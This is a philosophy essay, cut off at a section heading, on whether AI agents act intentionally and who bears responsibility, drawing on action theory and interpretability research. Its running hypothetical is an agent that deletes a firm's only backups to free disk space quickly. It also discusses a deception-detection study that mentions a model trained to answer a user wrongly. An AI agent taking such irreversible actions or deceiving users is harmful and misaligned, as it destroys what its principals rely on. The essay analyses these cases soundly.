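# Whether the Behaviour of AI Systems Is Intentional Action, and What Follows for Responsibility

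## The question and its terms

In philosophy, an intentional action is something a person does on purpose or for a reason, rather than something that happens to her or that she does by accident. Philosophers developed the idea with human beings in mind, mainly in the decades after Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and the essays Donald Davidson began publishing in 1963. Engineers have since built AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with software tools, so that their outputs change files, websites or other systems. People disagree about whether such a system acts intentionally when it deletes a file or sends a message, or whether these events only happen through it.

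We say that volcanoes destroy villages and that detergent cleans stains, though neither has purposes, so using such verbs for an AI system does not settle whether it acts intentionally. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Hong Yu Wong describes sceptics who take all talk of AI "doing things" as a manner of speaking. He also points out that in the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig assume the opposite, that AI systems are agents that perform actions, and never defend this assumption.

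### Events, behaviour and actions

An event is anything that happens, such as a gust of wind taking a man's hat. Behaviour is anything a body or a machine does, whether or not it has control over it, as when a doctor taps the man's knee and his leg kicks. An action is something the man himself does, though he may not realise he is doing it. In an example of Davidson's, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and so alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are both his actions, but only the first is intentional, because it is the only one he did on purpose.

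When a woman raises her arm, her arm goes up, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what else there is to her raising it. Many philosophers of action have tried to identify this extra element, proposing a desire, an act of will or an intention. Anscombe thought this approach was mistaken because, in her view, when we call an action intentional we are not mentioning any extra feature it had at the time.

"Intentionality" is the property of being about something, which thoughts and sentences have. It is distinct from doing something intentionally. A daydream about Lisbon has intentionality even if the dreamer didn't mean to daydream. The two notions are easy to confuse because the literature uses similar words for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, for instance, uses the phrase "the intentionality of intentional action" and also "intentional mental states", meaning states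 such as beliefs that represent things.

Whether an AI system's states are really about anything is a separate question. The philosopher John Searle held that a machine can have only derived intentionality, which is meaning that exists because people assign it or interpret the thing that way, as with the paint on a road sign. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related warning that predicting a system well by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, a strategy Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance, is not yet evidence that its states are really about anything. This bears on intentional action only if acting intentionally requires beliefs and desires. Many philosophers think it does, but that claim needs an argument.

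### Acting under a description

A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is Smith's. Anscombe, in a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, insists that sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are one action. That action is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" and unintentional under "sawing Smith's plank". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally with the same blow.

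So the question "was it intentional?" is incomplete without a description of the action. Alvin Goldman, unlike Anscombe, counted two actions in such cases, one of which generates the other. But on his view too, the man does not intentionally saw Smith's plank, and the choice between the two ways of counting doesn't seem to matter for AI.

It is much harder to judge whether someone acts intentionally when they foresee a result and do not care than when they are ignorant of it. Suppose a man earns his wages by pumping water into a house, learns that the water is poisoned, and goes on pumping. He is pumping intentionally, but is he also intentionally poisoning the people inside? Anscombe held that "I was only doing my job" is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional, although she immediately asked whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. The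 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* (2009) holds instead that he poisons them intentionally, though he neither intends nor wants their deaths. Philosophers have not settled this question, and it matters a good deal here because an AI agent that does damage in the course of a task looks more like the man at the pump than like someone who set out to poison a household.

### Three uses of "intention"

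A critic who intends to write a book review next week, but has not yet opened the book, has an intention for the future. When the week comes, she types the first sentence intentionally. She also types it with a further aim, to finish by Friday, and this aim is the intention with which she acts.

The three do not always occur together. In the case of the unopened book, someone intends to act but has not yet done so, and a person who drums her fingers for no particular reason acts intentionally without any further aim. Anscombe warned against concluding that the word just has three meanings. She thought the temptation to say so showed that we do not understand the concept, and much of the later work is an attempt to find what unites the three uses.

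Most philosophers since Davidson have treated intending as a state of mind and explained the other two uses in terms of it. A minority who follow Anscombe begin with action already under way. For them, to intend to do something is to be on the way to doing it, however little of it one has done. Both views can be applied to an AI agent, whose output may include a line such as "next I will remove the old files", which resembles an intention for the future, and then a command that removes them in order to make room. The majority will ask whether some state inside the system functions as an intention, while the minority will look first at how the steps are connected.

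### From a model's output to a change in the world

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numerical settings called weights, which developers adjust during training until the function is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Where is the Mind?* (Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, 2026) describes the steps by which a language model produces text.

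1. The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers.
2. A stack of layers updates the vector. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens and a second step processes what has arrived.
3. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
4. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

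A reply of three hundred tokens therefore takes about three hundred passes through the same weights. Up to this point, the only thing in the world that has changed is a piece of text.

Engineers make an agent by wrapping the model in an ordinary program. The program sends the model a task, standing instructions and a list of available tools, one of which might run commands on a server. If the model's output contains a correctly formatted tool request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The program stops when the model returns a final answer or a preset limit is reached. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes such agents as acting through textual outputs that serve as inputs to an external structure, such as a software environment that executes code. The fact that the program carries out a deletion does not seem enough to show that the model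 only writes, since the man at the pump also works through pipes he never touches.

People use the word "agent" in different senses, which causes confusion. The AI company Anthropic reserves it for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, and calls a system a workflow if the model follows a path that programmers set in advance. Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, welcomes the definition and complains that most people who say "agent" assume that everyone shares their definition. Self-directing systems raise the question of intentional action most sharply. In *Designing agentic loops* (2025), Willison describes coding agents that run the code they have written, correct its errors and try experiments until they find something that works. This behaviour does not show that they are agents in the philosophical sense of beings with the capacity to act.

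### The backup case

In a hypothetical case, a firm runs an AI agent on its server, and an employee tells it to free 50 GB of disk space. The agent can delete old logs, which is slow, or backups, which is quick. It deletes the backups, and the firm later finds that it cannot restore its data.

Several descriptions are true of what happened. The system produced a string of tokens, issued a delete command, freed 50 GB, deleted the backups and left the firm with no way to restore its data. If a human employee had done this, we would ask her why, and use her answers to tell which of these things she did intentionally. She would say that she freed the space because someone told her to, and that she deleted the backups because that was the quick way to free it. Leaving the firm unable to restore its data was not a means to anything, and whether she did that intentionally depends on what she realised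 and on one's view of the man at the pump.

We can sort the descriptions of the AI agent's behaviour in the same way, but it is unclear whether the sorting describes anything the agent did for a reason or only how an observer finds it convenient to tell the story. We also aren't told what text the model produced before the deletion. It might have listed both options and noted that the backups were the only copies, or it might have issued the command without writing any of this first.

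### What deleted the backups?

Even someone who is sure that there was an action here has to say whose it was. An obvious candidate is the model, meaning the architecture and its weights, but the same model may be serving many other customers at that moment. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects the view that the model is what we deal with. Beckmann and Butlin report his reasons: a model is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different settings that no coherent character fits it. The last reason also weakens a familiar objection. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) lists, as one ground for doubting that AI systems have beliefs, that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users. This inconsistency counts against attributing beliefs to the model, but much less against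 attributing them to whatever answers one user.

The hardware is also a poor way to pick out a single AI system, because a provider may send successive steps of one conversation to servers in different cities, and one chip may handle several conversations at once.

The remaining candidate is the virtual instance, the literature's name for a single run of the model through one conversation or task, whatever machines it runs on. Beckmann and Butlin count this among the strongest candidates. Chalmers prefers the thread, a chain of such runs, because a system can hand a conversation from one model to another halfway through. Jonathan Birch disagrees with both views. He argues that every step is a separate processing event and that only the written record connects them, so the lasting partner in the conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the attention step carries forward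 far more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. This shows that a great deal of information passes between steps, but not whether it is the right kind to make one continuing agent. Beckmann and Butlin themselves call the connections "quasi-psychological".

Others would point to the character that the model presents, the helpful assistant with a name and a steady manner. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that such characters plausibly exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions, because we cannot predict a conversation efficiently without attributing these to them. They acknowledge that the argument works only if being predictable in this way is enough for having a mind, and they do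 not try to prove that it is. On their account, the character arises between the user and the model as each anticipates the other. The backup case has one instruction and then a series of commands, so there is little back-and-forth from which such a character could arise.

Finally, there is the company's product, the package that the firm installed. It includes one or more models, standing instructions, tools and the program that runs the loop. Wong discusses Pär Ågerfalk's view that machines do act autonomously, but on behalf of people and organisations. If this view is right, the deletion was the act of a machine working on behalf of some person or organisation, and we have to ask which one.

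Which of these acted matters because, as Beckmann and Butlin note, we hold individuals responsible for their own actions and not for those of others. If the run deleted the backups, what did it ceased to exist when the task ended, but if the model deleted them, it is still in use by everyone else.

### Two answers, and a separate question

One way to decide whether the deletion was intentional is to look at who or what did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* describes a tradition, going back at least to Plato and Aristotle, that treats intentional human action as the exercise of rational capacities, meaning the abilities to recognise reasons, weigh them, and believe or act on them. On this view, we cannot say what happened on the server until we know what kind of thing was at work there. According to Wong, philosophers who ask whether some behaviour was an action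 can usually skip the question of whether the system is an agent, because their examples are healthy adults, but with AI that question has to be answered first.

Philosophers also disagree on how to answer it. Christophe Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium at which Jeff Sebo proposed three levels of agency: minimal agency, which needs only goal-directed and adaptive behaviour; intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions; and rational agency, which adds the ability to revise these in response to reasons. Sebo wanted to ask which capacities AI systems have instead of whether they are "really" agents. Anandi Hattiangadi said at the same symposium that current language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that a resemblance in behaviour is no evidence that they do.

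The other answer is based on the structure of what the agent does. Anscombe wrote that the term "intentional" relates to a form of description of events. This form is an order of means and ends, which we can find by asking "Why?" of each description in turn. She denied that describing this order means reporting what goes on in the agent's mind. In the server case, her idea raises the question of whether deleting the backups was a means to freeing the space, and freeing the space a means to carrying out the instruction.

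The two answers can lead to different verdicts on the same deletion, but philosophers do not divide neatly between them. Wong reads Anscombe as also requiring the faculty of reason, because Anscombe's question applies only to someone who is in a position to answer it. How much of the structure could exist without the capacities is one of the hardest points in the dispute. It depends partly on whether reason is one more capacity added to simpler ones or something that changes all the others.

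Responsibility is a separate question. The Notre Dame essay says that we typically hold people responsible only for what they do intentionally and have under their control. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* gives an exception, the drunk driver who kills someone by accident and whom we rightly blame. Nor is acting intentionally always enough for blame. A three-year-old who hides her brother's shoe does it on purpose, but hardly anyone thinks her blameworthy in the way an adult would be. So showing that the agent deleted the backups intentionally would not be enough to show that it deserves blame. If the deletion was not intentional, we would still have to ask whether the employee, the firm or the vendor was at fault.

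## Intentional action as behaviour caused by beliefs, desires and intentions

According to the causal theory of action, behaviour is an intentional action rather than a mere event when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Davidson gave the theory its modern form, and it is probably still the most widely accepted account. It makes whether AI systems act intentionally partly an empirical question, because researchers can examine a language model to find out which internal states cause its output.

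### Davidson: reasons as causes

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one by going to Gus. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief a primary reason. The desire provides the goal, the belief connects the action to it, and together they show what, in Larry's view, counted in favour of going.

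Davidson's second claim was that this reason also causes the action. Suppose Gus sells cream soda too, and Larry wants some and knows Gus has it. Larry now has two belief-desire pairs, either of which would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut, not the soda. Davidson thought that only causation could account for the difference, and that the reason Larry acted on is the one that caused him to go.

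A. I. Melden had argued that intentions cannot cause actions. He held that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but a driver counts as intentionally signalling a turn only if he means to signal one, so the intention and the action are logically connected. Davidson replied that this connection holds only between our descriptions of them. For example, we call a burn a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things.

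Other philosophers try to meet Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. They say that Mary ate the asparagus for her health and not for the taste if she would have eaten it had it been healthy but bland, and would not have eaten it had it been delicious but unhealthy. On their view, what she would have done in these cases depends on the purpose of her action. An experimenter can check what an AI system would do in different cases by varying its instructions, without looking inside it.

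### Bratman: intention as a further state

Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intention is a state in addition to desire and belief. A man may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, yet not go to one for years. A desire is one consideration among others in deciding what to do, while an intention settles the decision and controls conduct when the time comes.

An intention also constrains later planning. A woman who intends to see the dentist at nine on Tuesday stops debating whether to go, works out which bus to take, and turns down a meeting at the same hour. She can want both the appointment and the meeting without fault, but she would be irrational to intend both, knowing that they clash. Davidson came to accept that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. In what is now the usual version of the theory, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which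 causes the movement.

### Deviant causal chains

Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement that they would justify, yet he did not let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general terms what it means for a desire and belief to cause an action "in the right way".

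Philosophers have proposed many conditions to rule out such cases. Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. But suppose the climber decides to let go, and the decision unnerves him so much that he slips. His nervousness comes between the decision and the slip, but nerve impulses come between every decision and movement, so Mele has to say which intermediate causes are acceptable. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's hands would have moved differently on a stickier rope if he had released it deliberately, but not when he slipped. Harry Frankfurt requires the agent's attitudes to keep guiding the behaviour while it happens. These conditions deal with the climber quite well. They work less well when the causal chain runs through someone else, such as a scientist who reads a paralysed man's intentions and stimulates his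 muscles to match. That chain can be as sensitive as the conditions require, yet it is disputed whether the man acts.

In another of Davidson's cases, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The natural remedy is to require that an intentional action follow the agent's plan. But then we have to say how closely, because a man who aims at the heart and hits the head has still killed intentionally. It doesn't help to require that reasons cause the action as they normally do when people act intentionally, because that presupposes the notion we are trying to define.

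An AI agent could also produce a deviant causal chain. The model might consider deleting the backups, reject the idea, and write out the command as an example of what it must not run. The surrounding program might then find a correctly formatted request in the text and run it. The model's representations of the backups, the space and the connection between them would have helped to cause the deletion, but not in the right way. So finding a representation of the goal among the causes of a command would not be enough to show that the agent acted intentionally.

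### What could fill these roles in an AI system

The obvious candidates for beliefs are patterns of activity inside the model. Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that for such a pattern to represent something, it must carry information about that thing and the model must use that information. The best example comes from a small model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board off its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to "flip" a piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The evidence is weaker for general-purpose models. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes, simple classifiers meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true, and found that they did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had learned from.

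Desire in Davidson's sense does not require longing, so the agent on the server need not long for disk space to have a desire. His term was "pro-attitudes", which include thinking an action is one's duty. An employee can clear a disk because her manager asked her to, without longing for anything. Millière and Buckner report Patrick Butlin's view that some AI agents do pursue goals, since they learn to choose outputs that help achieve them. He thinks most still lack desires in a fuller sense, because their designers supply the goals and the systems never form an integrated set of their own.

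A model's intention might be found in the text it writes or in its hidden activity. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call planning explicit in the first case and implicit in the second. A written line such as "next I will remove the old files" stays in the text, and every later step can draw on it, which is roughly the role Bratman gave intentions. But the written reasoning may not control the output. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the soundness of a model's written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether its answer was correct. This is a good reason to look at the hidden activity.

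### Plans inside language models

The best-known evidence of hidden planning comes from a study of rhyming. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether the model chose the rhyme in advance or only when it reached the last word, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept each, and traced which features had led to the last word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

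They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model ended the line with "habit" instead, changing the words in the middle to lead up to it. When they suppressed the features for both words and boosted one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. In 70% of cases across a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with a word they had planted. After a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when they planted "green", and a line ending in "a lone white rabbit" when they planted "rabbit".

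Lindsey and colleagues say that these are hand-picked successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

Later work on open models sets a stricter standard and gets more mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if an internal state causes the model to produce a certain later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. A model that already represents "Austin" on reading "The capital of Texas" meets the first condition but not the second, because it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

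The simplest test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose "an" over "a" before producing "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" reliably. Switching off the "accountant" features in cases a model had got right made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases it had got wrong greatly improved its choices. Neither change made much difference where the right answer was "a", the more common word. In rhyming couplets, these models often settled on a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead to it.

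Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a model encodes with what it uses. They tested fourteen open models from three families, the largest with 70 billion weights. In the largest models of all three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a run with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in one model, Gemma-3-27B, in 63% of runs at the most effective layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in the other thirteen, which kept using the rhyming word in the first line rather than the information at the line break.

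Maar and colleagues, by contrast, report implicit planning in 23 open models. Part of the disagreement is about where to look for planning, since Ma and Rui say that Maar and colleagues also found that most of these models keep the relevant state at the rhyming word itself. On Bratman's view, an intention is supposed to carry a decision forward, so a model that draws on the first line again when it produces the rhyme has something less like an intention than Gemma-3-27B does.

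Even the positive results fall short of showing an intention. Hanna and Ameisen note that their planning features seem simply to represent a word, whatever the context. Nothing in these features distinguishes a word the model is going to write from one it is merely representing, whereas intending to call someone an accountant is different from having accountants in mind. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, which looks more like having options than having settled on one. Ma and Rui acknowledge that a state inserted by hand may have effects it would not have in an ordinary run. None of these experiments examined an agent using tools, so they support the modest claim that some language models have states that represent a later output and help cause it.

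### The objection from derived intentionality

Searle would have denied that such states represent anything in their own right. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His replies seem sensible to people outside, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to make a system's states about something, so any meaning they have is derived from the people who interpret them. If he is right, the "rabbit" state is about rabbits only because researchers labelled it that way, and it cannot be a plan to write about rabbits.

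The state has effects in the model whether or not anyone labels it, but Millière and Buckner make clear that a real representation must also be capable of being wrong. A frog may have a neural state that flies usually trigger and bees sometimes do. To say that the state misrepresents the bee, we need a reason to think that its function is to detect flies. Many philosophers find that reason in evolution, which selected the state for catching flies. Training might give a model's states functions in the same way. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that it does when developers train a model on human preferences, because that process favours states that contribute to accurate answers. Training a model only to predict the next word does not seem enough. Searle would not have accepted this account, since he thought that functions, too, exist only relative to an observer.

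Emma Borg takes a middle position, on which a model's words have their ordinary public meaning, inherited from the community of speakers, but the model lacks the original intentionality that agency requires. On her view, we can read the agent's output as a command about backups without concluding that the agent has any thoughts about them.

### Baker's argument from the first person

Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers cannot act. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) sets out Baker's reasoning, which in outline is as follows.

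1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form an intention is to think, and endorse, a thought such as "I shall do A".
3. Such a thought requires a first-person perspective, which no description of oneself can replace. Oedipus could demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he was demanding his own arrest.
4. A machine only transforms its input by rules, and no amount of information about a thing from the outside ever forces the step to "this is me".

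Baker concluded that machines cannot form intentions, and therefore cannot lie, make promises or be malevolent. A language model that writes "I will delete the backups" would not meet her condition for forming intentions merely by producing the word "I".

Berkich disputes the second step. Davidson's account requires the agent to believe that by doing one thing it will do another, but this belief need not contain the thought "I". The system need only represent, of itself, that its action will have the result. He adds that Baker's requirement is too strict even for people, since a caveman who saw a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing.

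Berkich objects to the fourth step that Baker pictures every machine as a toy car following a route someone has notched into a disk. His counterexample is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which received a destination from mission control, then mapped the terrain and chose a route themselves. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and concedes that someone still has to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires. Within that limit, the reply seems right. Baker later accepted that a dog digging up its bone reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself, though she reserved the full first-person perspective for persons. But Davidson's work is awkward support for Berkich, because Davidson denied that even animals have beliefs.

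### Belief and desire as patterns in behaviour

All of this assumes that beliefs and desires are internal states that someone could find or fail to find. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, calls such theories deep, and contrasts them with shallow theories, on which having a belief is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Dennett's is the best-known shallow theory. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: from its physics, from its design, or by taking the intentional stance, which means working out what it ought to believe and want and expecting it to act accordingly. On his view, if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and the other methods could not feasibly do as well, the system really has those beliefs and desires. Dennett saw no principled way to separate systems that really have beliefs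 and desires from systems we treat as having them merely because it is convenient.

He did insist on attributing no more than is needed to predict a system's behaviour. A thermostat can't tell rooms from anything else, so it doesn't believe that the room is too hot. At most, it believes that something has too much of some property.

Frankish tried the method on ChatGPT 3.5, asking where Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and it told a fan called Sally to go there if she wanted to see the town where her favourite author was married. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the system the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. But he thinks a language model has no needs that informing or warning anyone would serve, so he credits it with only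 one desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which each move is a reply that is cooperative by the standards of human conversation. In his view, it says things intentionally but never asserts, advises or warns.

This may not carry over to agents. Frankish attributes more desires to people because their talk fits into a great deal of other behaviour, and the words of an agent that runs commands, checks the results and tries again also fit into at least some other behaviour. His point about needs still applies to such an agent.

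Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further. They begin with what anyone can observe, such as that ChatGPT understands a question and answers it. Answering makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that ChatGPT answers also justifies us in attributing those beliefs and intentions to it. They reject the objection that the system is just predicting text because it depends entirely on the word "just". If the system predicts text, it does not follow that this is all it does, in the same way that it does not follow from Michael Jordan being a basketball player that he is just a basketball player.

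This refutes a bad argument, but a sceptic can reverse Cappelen and Dever's own. If answering a question requires intentions, then anyone who doubts that ChatGPT has intentions should also doubt that it answers questions, and say instead that it produces text we use as an answer. Cappelen and Dever argue that our ordinary talk about these systems is neither loose nor a pretence. Even if they are right about how people talk, they need a further argument to show that what people say is true.

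### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Anyone who infers a goal from behaviour must also attribute beliefs, and a different goal paired with different beliefs will often fit the same behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe, falsely, that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, that suggests the second explanation.

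Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind find the same ambiguity in language models. One model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is more likely to be carrying out a trained response than trying to deceive her. Role-play makes intentions even harder to identify, because a model that lies in a fictional scenario may be trying to create a false belief or following what it takes to be an instruction to play a liar. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the scenario in small ways to see which changes alter the behaviour, but warn that a new prompt may also change what the model believes.

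Such tests cannot decide between interpretations that predict the same behaviour in every scenario. Frankish accepts that we could interpret ChatGPT as having beliefs about Balzac, or as having beliefs only about which sentences make good moves, and he suspects that both interpretations would predict its behaviour equally well. If so, he thinks they are two ways of describing the same pattern. A deep theorist has to say that one may be true and the other false, and that we could never tell which from behaviour.

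### The verdict on the backup case

For a deep theorist, the agent deleted the backups intentionally only if one of its internal states represented freeing space as the goal, another represented deleting the backups as a way to do that, and the two together produced and guided the command. The experiments on rhyme make it somewhat more plausible that a language model can have such states, but they don't show that this agent had them. A line in its output such as "the backups are the quickest to remove" would be evidence that it did, but not proof. Searle and Baker would deny that the agent acted intentionally, whatever an inspection of its internal states found.

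On Dennett's view, whether the agent deleted the backups intentionally depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. Suppose it deletes the logs instead when those are quicker to remove, stops once it has 50 GB, and tries another method when a command fails. Then the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it wanted to free the space and believed that deleting the backups would do so, which on this view means it deleted them intentionally. If it deletes backups whenever the words "disk space" come up, whether or not the disk is full, a trained response explains its behaviour just as well. Frankish's account of chatbots, applied unchanged to the agent, would give a third answer, that issuing the command was an intentional move in the chat game and the loss of the backups was only an effect of it.

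On Davidson's account, even if the deletion was intentional, the agent did not intentionally leave the firm unable to restore its data, since nothing suggests that it had a pro-attitude towards that result. If it foresaw the loss, it is like the man at the pump.

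## Intentional action as an order of means and ends

Anscombe thought that an action is intentional because of how the things someone is doing fit together, each as a means to the next. On her account, we can often see this order without knowing anything about inner causes. She therefore rejected the causal theorist's approach, which has to look inside an agent for the states that produced its behaviour. If she is right, the log of an AI agent's actions on the server may tell us more about whether its behaviour is intentional than the activity inside the model does.

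### The question "Why?"

Anscombe starts from the claim, quoted in McGinn's *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, that intentional actions are those "to which a certain sense of the question 'Why?' has application". In this sense, the question asks for the person's reason for acting. "Why are you holding your breath?" normally asks for a reason, while "Why are you hiccuping?" asks only for a cause. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully reply that she didn't know she was doing it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Anscombe also had to exclude cases such as a gasp at the hiss of a snake. The person knows that she gasped and what caused it, but the hiss was not her reason for gasping.

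Someone who says she is doodling "for no particular reason" still accepts the question "Why?", just as "none" is an answer to how much money she has in her pocket. A single intentional action can therefore lack a further purpose. But Anscombe argued that this could not be the only answer people ever gave, because the concept of intentional action depends on there being chains of reasons. If nobody ever did one thing in order to do another, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

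Her best-known chain comes from another version of the man at the pump. In this version he is part of the plot, and the people in the house lead a government he wants to bring down. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, lists the answers the man would give when asked why. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the house's water supply, filling the supply to poison the people inside, and poisoning them to bring down the government. Each answer redescribes the same action in a wider setting, so by explaining why he is moving his arm, the man also says what he is doing.

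The man must see each step as a way of achieving the next. Someone who knows that his camera is in the basement cannot be going upstairs to fetch it. Anscombe's general condition is that a person who does P in order that Q cannot keep that intention while accepting that Q won't happen if he does P. But he needn't be right about what leads to what. Millgram notes that she seems to allow for a very ignorant man who believes that an official can cancel an eclipse. The man at the pump also hopes that a new government will bring about a utopia, but he has no idea how it would do so, so his action extends only as far as bringing down the government.

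### Why intention might not be an extra ingredient

Anscombe later compared seeing this order to stepping back from a pointillist painting and seeing the figure. The man's intention is not a further item alongside the things he is doing, just as the figure is not another dot.

She also argued that an intention could not be something separate from the action. Millgram reconstructs the argument with a cook who is chopping vegetables on a board that, unknown to him, still has soap on it. He is intentionally making a salad and unintentionally getting soap into it. If his intention were separate from the chopping, it would have to determine which of these descriptions was the intentional one. But then nothing in the chopping would limit the choice, and the cook could be chopping vegetables as part of his commute, or in order to enlist in the army. A murderer could likewise escape blame by deciding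 that he intended only to earn his wages.

Millgram doubts that this would persuade Bratman, and it probably shouldn't. For Bratman, an intention is a state that directs what the cook does, so it has to fit the kitchen, the knife and what he has already chopped. A state that directs him in making a salad could not equally well be an intention to commute. Bratman can also accept that intentional actions have an order of means and ends, and say that they have it because the agent's plan represents it.

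The dispute still matters for AI. On Bratman's view, the sequence of an agent's commands is only evidence of a plan, while on Anscombe's, the order in those commands is what makes the behaviour intentional, if it is the right kind of order.

### Explaining one action by another

Michael Thompson developed Anscombe's idea into what he calls naive action theory. Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, illustrates it with a cook who says, "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette." This explanation is naive because it explains one action by another. A sophisticated explanation would mention a state of mind, such as her wanting an omelette. Thompson thinks naive explanations are more basic, whereas most philosophers assume that a sophisticated explanation underlies every naive one.

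Thompson suggests that a person is doing something intentionally just when she is doing something else because she is doing it. A cook is making an omelette intentionally, for example, if she is breaking eggs because she is making one. This leads to a regress. If she has a reason for breaking the eggs, she is breaking them intentionally too, so she must be doing some smaller thing because she is breaking them. Thompson accepts that anyone who does one thing intentionally does infinitely many things intentionally.

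This is perhaps acceptable for a hand movement, which we can divide as often as we like, but less so for a language model, which writes a command one token at a time. If the model writes a token because it is issuing a delete command, Thompson's condition requires some smaller thing that it does because it is writing the token. The only candidates are calculations inside the model, and it would be odd to say that the model performs these for a reason. Taken strictly, the condition might therefore exclude AI agents just because their output comes in indivisible units, which seems to be a flaw in the condition rather than evidence about AI.

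Unsuccessful actions raise another difficulty. Someone says she is getting a knife because she is making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, then finds there is no jelly. She was not making the sandwich after all, but she still had a reason for getting the knife. It seems her reason must have been that she wanted a sandwich, and that it would have been the same if there had been jelly. An AI agent could be in a similar position if it deleted files to free space on one disk and the files turned out to be on another.

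Thompson replies that this argument proves too much. All the knives might have been dirty, and then she would not have been getting a knife either. By the same reasoning, people would only ever have reasons to try to do things, which Thompson finds absurd. Speaks points out that this reply shows at most that the argument contains a mistake, without identifying it. Thompson's deeper answer is that wanting and intending are ways of being under way with an action, even one that is soon interrupted.

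Thompson treats the action we explain as part of the action that explains it, as breaking the eggs is part of making the omelette. Zheng, in *A New Kind of Action Explanation and The Life of Complex Action*, objects that the two may instead be separate parts of a larger action. For example, a cook might open a window because she is frying fish. Both actions are part of making dinner, but neither is part of the other. An AI agent's log may contain similar steps, such as pausing a scheduled job because the agent is moving the files that the job uses. The order we are looking for may therefore branch, rather than form a single series in which each action is part of the next.

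### Lavin on the unity of an action over time

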